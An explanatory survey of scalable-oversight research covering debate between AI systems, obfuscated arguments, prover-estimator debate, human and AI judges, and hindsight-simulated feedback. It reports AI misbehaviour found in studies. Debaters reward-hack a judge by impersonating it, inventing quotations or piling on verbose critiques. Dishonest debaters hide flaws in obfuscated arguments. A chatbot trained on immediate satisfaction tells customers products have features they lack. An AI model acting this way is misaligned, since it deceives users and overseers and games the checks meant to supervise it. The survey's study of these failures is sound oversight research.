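Weak-to-strong training uses the evaluator's judgments, mistakes included, and depends on the student not copying the mistakes. Debate is meant to prevent the mistakes by having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's answer. A judge who could not have found a flaw alone may still recognize it once the second system points it out.

### The rules of the game

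In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a game for two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and chooses the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount.

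"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides between the answers, not every argument about beaches and weather. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debates.

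The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, each debater does best by telling the truth convincingly. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis, which they began testing on images of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. Both had the whole image, and they took turns choosing the only six pixels shown to the judge, an image classifier.

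The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. Given six random pixels and no debate, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose between only two digits in the debate, instead of ten. The debaters also couldn't lie about pixels, a protection that few real disputes have.

### Why a limited judge could settle hard questions

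The complete case for an answer is a tree of claims, objections and replies, usually far too large to read. A debate follows one path through the tree. If both debaters always make their strongest move, the outcome of that path shows which side the whole tree supports. Similarly, a beginner can get a good idea of which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

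Irving and colleagues make this precise with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. Let H be a judge whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, the judge computes H(q). If Alice may supply evidence x, the judge can also settle questions where the right x is hard to find but easy to check, as in a sudoku. Once Bob joins, the question becomes whether

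∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

is true, meaning that Alice has some statement x that convinces the judge whatever reply y Bob makes. Longer debates add more of these alternating layers. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

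The same halving works for a simulation. Simulating thirty years in hourly steps takes about 263,000 steps. If Alice misreports the final state, about 18 rounds of halving find one step she got wrong, and the judge recomputes it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) later proved that the judge needs to check very little of such a debate. For any problem that debate can settle, the number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds a fixed number of checks.

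These results assume perfect players, and Irving and colleagues call them analogies. The halving trick also fails if the simulation includes randomness. A dishonest Alice could choose the random part of each step so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for such simulations.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

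In the debate about primes, Bob wins because he can tell which half of the range contains the error. Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument in which nobody can tell where the error is. They discovered this in debates between people. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are false, and neither debater knows which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

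The dishonest debater can make a flawed argument without deliberately planting the error. To defend a wrong answer, it picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

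Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying the false one in every round would amount to factoring the number. A judge might still reject the dishonest argument, because a proof that the test works is visibly easier to check than a search for factors. But Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, and those looked just like honest arguments.

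They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument in two situations: when it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or when it is robust enough to remain correct despite a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that an honest player can win with a realistic amount of computation, even when the AI system being examined behaves partly at random. But the debater must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, so the debate loses the advantage of following only one short path through it.

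Prover-estimator debate tries to keep the short path. It first appeared in 2025, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in the original main theorem. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that her answer is right. Alice then splits her argument into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability of each. She chooses one subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it again. In the last round, the judge decides a claim small enough to check directly.

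At the start, Alice earns a small reward that depends on how likely Bob thinks her answer is. After that, she gains only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors, and she gains more from larger errors. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies, an honest Alice eventually recovers everything she lost to his earlier lies.

Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument from ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation, and Bob doesn't need to find the flaw.

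But Bob can be equally doubtful about an honest argument. An honest debater can win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority finding changes at most 20% of the time. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 10, so 5% doubt about each step could produce 50% doubt about the conclusion.

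Alice loses if she has no stable argument for a true answer. Dishonest arguments still fail, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that debate needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. They suggest that debaters could prove exact mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

The theorem does not yet provide a practical training method. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. The proof also constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the correct answers. So it shows that a good estimator exists, but experiments would have to test whether training produces one.

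### Training with a critic

The clearest evidence on training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is like RLHF but with an AI judge. Their judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, which they kept unchanged throughout. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, so a program could check the final answers. Apart from one comparison run, they used the correct answers only to measure the results.

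In the baseline, the model plays Alice and writes a solution, and the judge gives eight independent verdicts on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who criticizes the solution before the judge decides. Bob receives the remaining share, so if six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25. For the comparison run, Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that checked each answer against the correct one.

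| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

With one more decimal place, the performance gap recovered is

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

The lower reference here is the score of the baseline method, in which the same judge trains the same model without a critic. In the weak-to-strong experiments it was the weak teacher's own score, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7% of the new problems on its own. Measured from that score, debate would have recovered 76% of the gap, but the baseline alone would have recovered 56%.

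A gain of two percentage points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the judge's stability more important. They measured how well its verdicts correlated with whether the answers were correct, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy declined, which is reward hacking. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

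With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This would help developers who have no correct answers to check against, because they could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

Debate training also led to reward hacking. In early trials without a length limit, Bob wrote increasingly long critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right, because the judge favoured verbose arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance between the two players, but they also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error fully. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way. Prompting Bob to confirm correct solutions was no substitute for the limits. He was rewarded only for verdicts against Alice, so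 he learned to find fault anyway.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words. Reward hacking then began sooner, but letting Alice rebut the critique offset much of the damage. The transcripts are less encouraging than the scores, because Bob often invented quotations from Alice's solution in debates without a rebuttal, and Alice started using capital letters and making accusations when she could reply.

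Another experiment may explain why debate did worse than training on verified answers. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. He improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognize correct solutions. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to sway for Bob to learn what would persuade it.

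Debate has not reduced reward hacking in every study. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics. Accuracy rose there too, but reward hacking got worse, with the critic using spurious objections to exploit the judge. Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to debate. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no objective answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

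### When a critic helps

A critic is useful only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge makes use of it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested both conditions without training any models. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge. Researchers usually assign the adviser an answer, which may be wrong, but here the adviser defended its own answer. The judge labeled solutions to programming and visual logic problems as correct or incorrect. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

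Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no clear effect for the other two. One of the gains shrank to 7 points when the judge received simpler instructions. The critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones in the three successful pairs, but about equally good in the other two. In all five pairs, the debating model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage alone was not enough for debate to help.

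The successful judges also checked the critic's objections, while the others mostly summarized them. For one unsuccessful pair, judges who reached the right verdict had checked for themselves in 82% of the reviewed consultancy cases but only 31% of the debates. Five pairs are too few to show a general rule, and the successful pairs were also the most capable.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming debate that worked as intended. The task was to construct a tree (a branching network) of n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total s. The solution rejected only totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and approved the solution. The critic pointed out the correct limit and suggested trying n = 3 and s = 3, where the minimum is 5. The judge worked through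 that case and rejected the solution.

In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge dismissed the objection by citing a special rule that was not in the code.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in these experiments. For the successful pairs, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full debate or only the opening statements. Kenton and colleagues found otherwise with their weakened judge, but they were training the players, and rebuttals may matter more when a critic is learning to bluff.

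### Cooperative advisers and wider gaps

If debaters learn to bluff, one alternative is to have them cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two advisers change their minds. Each reads the other's argument, identifies the point on which the disagreement depends, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then decides. In the comparison debates, the advisers must defend their original answers throughout.

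The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. Average accuracy across the experiments was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without advice | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better adviser's original answer | 64.6% |

Debate did no better than choosing an adviser at random, which would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution did better than debate, but slightly worse than always trusting the better adviser. A judge would not know in advance which adviser was better, but the comparison shows that the discussion added little to what that adviser already knew. The judge contributed even less, since in tests with one of the judges, the advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their answer at least 99.5% of the time.

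Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a dishonest model would threaten debate and disagreement resolution about equally. Debate, however, rewards a player for exposing the other's errors. If two cooperative advisers share a false belief, the judge hears no objection to it.

Larger differences in ability make oversight harder. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured these differences with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. They studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each have a 90% chance of success have an 81% chance overall.

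Engels and colleagues estimated a success rate of 51.7% for debate at a gap of 400 points in general ability. Their estimates for three other games, including one about finding malicious code, ranged from 9.4% to 13.5%. Debate's higher rate means little, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The results were more hopeful on three of four question sets, where more capable judges did better and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none had been trained to debate.

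### How a dispute about driving would end

Elasky and colleagues' programming debate ended in a small claim the judge could check. Whether a dispute about a social or climate system would also end in such a claim depends on which objection decides it. The illustrative tree below uses Onat and colleagues' averages for self-driving electric cars charged with electricity from natural gas.

- Alice's claim: this driving software cuts a car's whole-life emissions, because the car produces 3.7 tonnes less in operation.
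  - Bob's first objection: the sensors and other components add about 2.4 tonnes in manufacturing.
    - How it ends: the judge finds the entry in the inventory and subtracts it.
  - Bob's second objection: owners will drive more, so factories will have to make more replacements, which adds another 3.9 tonnes.
    - Alice's reply: that figure comes from asking 330 adults how much more they would drive.
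      - How it ends: the debaters disagree about whether people will do what they told the survey.

The judge can settle the first objection, because confirming the extra emissions from manufacturing takes no expertise. After subtracting them and accounting for a small difference in recycling, the judge finds that the software still saves about 1.5 tonnes, so Alice's claim still holds. The second objection decides the dispute because it turns that saving into an increase of about 2.4 tonnes, but it rests on a modelling assumption that the judge cannot check. The judge can confirm that the survey took place and that the arithmetic is right, but has little data on real driving to compare with the survey answers.

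Further rounds would not help, because the debaters have already found the point they disagree on. This problem differs from obfuscation, where a flaw exists but nobody can locate it. Requiring stable arguments doesn't solve it either, since an argument that depends on one uncertain assumption can still be stable. In prover-estimator debate, Bob could reasonably give the assumption a 50% chance, but the last round would then compare his estimate with the judge's opinion. If the judge is guessing, Alice earns her reward by predicting the guess. Two cooperative advisers might identify the assumption sooner, then agree on a probability that neither has good reason to believe.

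The most useful outcome would be for a debater to admit that nobody knows the answer. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who successfully argues that a question cannot be settled, without making this an easy way to win every debate. Such a verdict would stop training from rewarding false confidence, but developers would still not know which software to prefer.

A dispute about a climate simulation could divide in the same way. If the debaters disagree about whether a computer ran the model correctly, and the model contains no randomness, halving leads to one step that the judge can recompute. But recomputing steps cannot settle whether the model represents clouds correctly. A policy forecast may also depend on many such assumptions. If it needs ten of them to hold, it is as unstable as the ten-step argument, and prover-estimator debate could reject it even if it is right.

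People can still use debate to decide which evidence to collect. In the driving example, researchers could lend self-driving cars to several hundred households and record how far they travel, replacing the survey's predictions with measurements within a year or two. The judge could then check much of the second objection too. But for a planetary-scale decision, the deciding assumption may be about how the whole climate or many governments will respond, and no trial of that size could produce results before the decision.

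## AI debates on contested science, judged by people

In most of the debate experiments described so far, the judges were AI models. People who have to approve a climate policy usually have opinions about the climate already, so they may reach a verdict before either debater makes an argument. Two recent studies tested whether AI debates can correct people who start out wrong about a scientific question.

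### Judges who disagree about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States with opposing views on COVID-19 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed 121 claims whose truth researchers had already established, for instance that pregnant women with the virus run a higher risk of severe illness.

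Each judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then answered again after three rounds of argument. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, defended opposite answers. In consultancy, a single copy defended an answer assigned at random. The AI advisers could quote from both reliable and misleading web pages, but the judges could read only the arguments, not the pages themselves.

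Each method produced 448 usable sessions. With debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

Rahman and colleagues also checked whether the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better: someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Before hearing any arguments, the judges did worse than if they had always said 50%. After debate, they did slightly better than that.

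The comparison between the two methods probably makes debate look better than it is. The judges did the consultancy sessions first, so they had practice before the debates. The researchers then picked 51 of these judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This matters less for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1%, because the same people gave both answers, although thoughtful people may also be quicker to correct themselves.

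Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. Each figure compares two sets of roughly 220 sessions, so its standard error is about 4.5 points if the sessions are treated as independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the mainstream judges' gain, but it could easily explain the sceptics' gain. The difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant either (p = 0.13).

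Mainstream judges gained so much from debate partly because they did badly with a single adviser. Their odds of a correct answer in consultancy were 0.70 times those of the sceptics, though this too could be chance (p = 0.11). In debate, the two groups did about equally well. The study is therefore better evidence that a second adviser protects people from a misleading first one than that debate changes sceptics' minds.

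The evidence on climate claims is thinner. An appendix to the preprint describes a test on 184 climate claims and states that only AI models judged it. Their accuracy rose most when a single adviser argued for the truth and fell sharply when the adviser argued for a falsehood, while debate gave smaller but steadier gains. About four in five of the claims were true, so a judge that approved every claim would have scored nearly 80%. However, the abstract of the published version reports human judges on both COVID-19 and climate, with debate 4 to 10 points ahead of consultancy (the single-adviser method). Since the advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, the advantage on climate was presumably nearer 4.

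### Technologies that few people know about

Most people had firm views on COVID-19 by 2025. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten subjects on which people's beliefs are weaker, such as nuclear fusion, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. They collected judgements from 507 people, who each took part in one session.

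Participants first chose which of two general statements they believed, for example that people had or had not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Then they chose between two more specific statements, such as that the United States in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated which specific statement was true, and the participant chose again.

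The percentages published by Carro and colleagues translate into the following numbers of people:

| Method | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong at first, then switched | Right at first, then switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

A single adviser changed many people's minds, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. It also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale. In debate, people who were wrong switched about three times as often as people who were right, which is the effect an oversight method needs.

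The improvement with debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the groups were small. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more errors to correct. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the two methods could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources and did not have experts verify them.

Prior beliefs still mattered after the debate. Among people whose general belief was right, accuracy on the specific question rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Among those whose general belief was wrong, it rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, so there is little evidence that debating one claim corrects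 a person's broader beliefs about a subject.

### Several judges instead of one

Carro and colleagues then examined whether several judges would do better than one. After the experiments ended, they sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. Under a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final figure for human judges in the study.

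Most of that rise came from the debates, since the groups voted both before and after. The contribution of voting itself follows from a simple formula. If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

In the experiments the voters came from, individual judges were correct about 58.6% of the time after a debate. At that rate, the formula gives 63% accuracy for a majority of three, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues measured. The majority was therefore about four points more accurate than a single judge.

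Adding evaluators helps little when they share a mistake, and voting lowers accuracy when p is below one half. At 44%, roughly the accuracy of people who had started with a wrong general belief, the formula gives 41%. With confidence weighting, groups reached 86.1% accuracy when most members had started with the right general belief and 44.4% when most had started with the wrong one.

Discussion did not improve accuracy either. Some participants talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confident judgements were more accurate. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. A developer could train only on the confident judgements, as Ansh suggests, but would have to discard nearly three-quarters of all judgements.

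### Replacing people with AI judges

People took about 11 minutes to judge each of the COVID-19 debates. At that rate, judging 100,000 debates would take more than 18,000 hours, so developers would like AI models to judge them instead. Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge when they trained a model with debate.

Rahman and colleagues are optimistic about this. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants and asked it to judge as those people would. With debate, these imitations were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without those details. But the imitations didn't reproduce the people's judgments well. They agreed with the people they were imitating in only 66% of debates, no more than GPT-4o did without the details. GPT-4o was also judging debates between copies of itself, so these results don't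 show that a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

Carro and colleagues found that debate's benefit for people did not carry over reliably to AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

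Most of these models scored far above the human judges' 57.6%, probably because their training data covered the technologies. A developer who looked only at the final score would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to a person, even though reading the debate seems to have made the model less accurate. The change in accuracy is more informative than the final score if the judge will later face questions that its training data doesn't answer. A judge that becomes less accurate after hearing both sides would reward the debater that misled it.

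Carro and colleagues tested how AI judges handle mistaken beliefs by instructing some of them to hold the wrong general belief about a technology. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the assigned belief may have been following the first instruction.

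Panels of AI judges were not a reliable remedy. Expanding them from three to seven members brought no significant improvement. In seven-member panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed models and personas, where minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Mixing may make it less likely that all the judges share an error, but the experiment could not separate the effect of the models from that of the personas.

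Evidence that debate helps people therefore doesn't justify trusting an AI judge in their place. Developers would have to test each model they wanted to use as a judge, preferably on facts established after its training ended.

### Evaluators who defer

In both studies the advisers defended answers they had been assigned, so a single adviser was wrong about half the time. An AI system in ordinary use gives its own best answer and is usually right, so evaluators are tempted to accept whatever answer it gives.

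In an influential early study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that people's habit of deferring to the model explains part of this result. They reanalysed 399 of the attempts, all on questions of factual knowledge. Participants who ended up right had sent fewer messages than those who ended up wrong, 4.5 on average against 5.6, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

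Such a strategy can look like successful oversight. Imagine questions with two possible answers, of which a person knows 30% and guesses the rest, scoring 65% alone. The model is right 75% of the time, on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, the pair scores

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825

or 82.5%. Together they beat both the person and the model, yet every error the model makes on an unfamiliar question gets through. As models take on harder problems, evaluators will know fewer of the answers and catch fewer of the errors.

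Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 British freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Participants with this guidance scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

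The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, although their confidence rose less than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as support for its answer. The same could easily happen with a climate policy drafted by AI. An official who finds no evidence against the policy may have searched in the wrong place, and if the policy is unprecedented, the evidence may not exist yet.

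Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, not multi-round debates, and that their results show little about scalable oversight in general. However, they know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than they did after hearing a frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen. The two debate studies compared debate with advisers who argued for assigned answers, so neither tested this.

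People judging a debate can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge AI debates about detective stories. They found that manipulated presentation shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right.

### From settled claims to climate policy

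Both debate studies used only questions with settled answers. Rahman and colleagues removed vague claims and those that depended on time or context. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarized subjects because these often have no ground truth. They point out that debate might change people's opinions on such subjects without improving their judgement.

A dispute over a carbon tax would include some questions like those in the experiments and others that are quite different:

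| Question in the dispute | What could show that a judge is right |
|---|---|
| Have human emissions warmed the planet? | Established science |
| Which industries does the draft exempt? | The text of the draft |
| Did an earlier tax abroad reduce emissions? | Studies of that tax, which may disagree |
| How much will this tax reduce emissions over thirty years? | Nothing, until the thirty years have passed |
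| Is the reduction worth the jobs it may cost? | No fact alone, because people weigh jobs and emissions differently |

The questions about warming and exemptions closely resemble the tested claims, so the experiments give some reason to expect that debate would help with them. *Automated Fact-Checking of Climate Change Claims with Large Language Models* (2024) describes Climinator, a tool in which several language models argue about a climate claim, drawing on sources such as the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Even when the developers added a model that argued from a position of climate denial, the exchange reliably converged on the scientific consensus. This result also supports using debate for claims on which a consensus exists, but it doesn't show what such models would do without one.

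The question about the earlier tax falls in between. A judge can check what the studies measured and whether a debater has quoted them correctly. But researchers have to estimate what emissions would have been without the tax to say what it achieved, and competent researchers may disagree about that estimate. Debate could expose a weak estimate but still not establish the true figure.

When a policy depends on a thirty-year forecast, debate can help by correcting false statements about the present, such as a wrong figure for current emissions. But people who learn that several of the facts are sound may also become more confident in the forecast, which those facts don't settle. A single verdict on the whole policy would hide the difference between the facts and the forecast. Judges could instead rule on each factual claim separately and leave the forecast and the choice of aims open, so that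 developers would know which verdicts they could check.

Accuracy has no clear meaning for the trade-off between jobs and emissions. A debate may help people understand what they would gain and lose, but if someone then switches from opposing the tax to supporting it, nobody can score the switch as a correction. Giving confident judges' votes more weight makes sense on a factual question because those judges are right more often, but on a question of values it would just give more power to the people who are surest of themselves.

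## Feedback given after simulated consequences

Someone who rates advice right after reading it has to guess how it will turn out for the person who follows it. Debate can correct some of the facts behind that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes removing the guess through reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. An AI model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the simulated result.

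### Why immediate ratings reward optimism

The evaluator bases much of the guess on the advice itself. If a shopping chatbot tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects to be pleased with it and rates the chatbot highly, whether or not the claim is true. RLHF then makes such claims more common, even if the chatbot has no intention to deceive. Liang and colleagues call the result a positive illusion, in which the model invents or exaggerates good features and omits or plays down bad ones.

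*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports how often a chatbot told customers that the cheapest item had the feature they wanted, before and after training on immediate satisfaction. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When it had information that the item lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Better product information would therefore not be enough to make such a chatbot honest.

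### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues describe the problem with two quantities. In simplified form, let a be what the user does after hearing the advice, s a possible state of the world, and U(s, a) the benefit to the user of doing a if s is true. Then

foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s, a)

expected hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s, a)

where each sum runs over the possible states. The probabilities b(s) are the user's own after hearing the advice. The probabilities w(s) come from the simulator, which has not read the advice. In both cases the advice affects what the user does, but only in the foresight value does it also affect how good that action looks.

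Suppose a customer wants an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1 to the customer, buying a television without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot doesn't know whether a certain model has 8K. If it says yes, the customer becomes 95% sure and buys the television, with a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If it admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing, for a value of 0. Immediate ratings therefore favour the false assurance. Now suppose a simulator puts the chance of 8K at 30%, regardless of what the chatbot says. The purchase then has an expected hindsight value of 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so ratings given after the simulation favour admitting ignorance.

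### From advice to training

In the experiments, the advisers were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, stood in for the people. Training went as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks the adviser about three products whose features only the adviser can see.
2. The customer buys one of the three or nothing.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, supplies the outcome, such as whether the product meets the customer's requirement.
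4. The customer, now acting as evaluator, compares two shops and picks the one with the better service, taking both the conversation and the outcome into account.
5. The researchers train the adviser on these choices.

The last step used either PPO, which relies on a reward model as in ordinary RLHF, or DPO, which adjusts the adviser directly from the comparisons. Each adviser learned from 10,000 comparisons. The baseline used the same procedure without the outcome.

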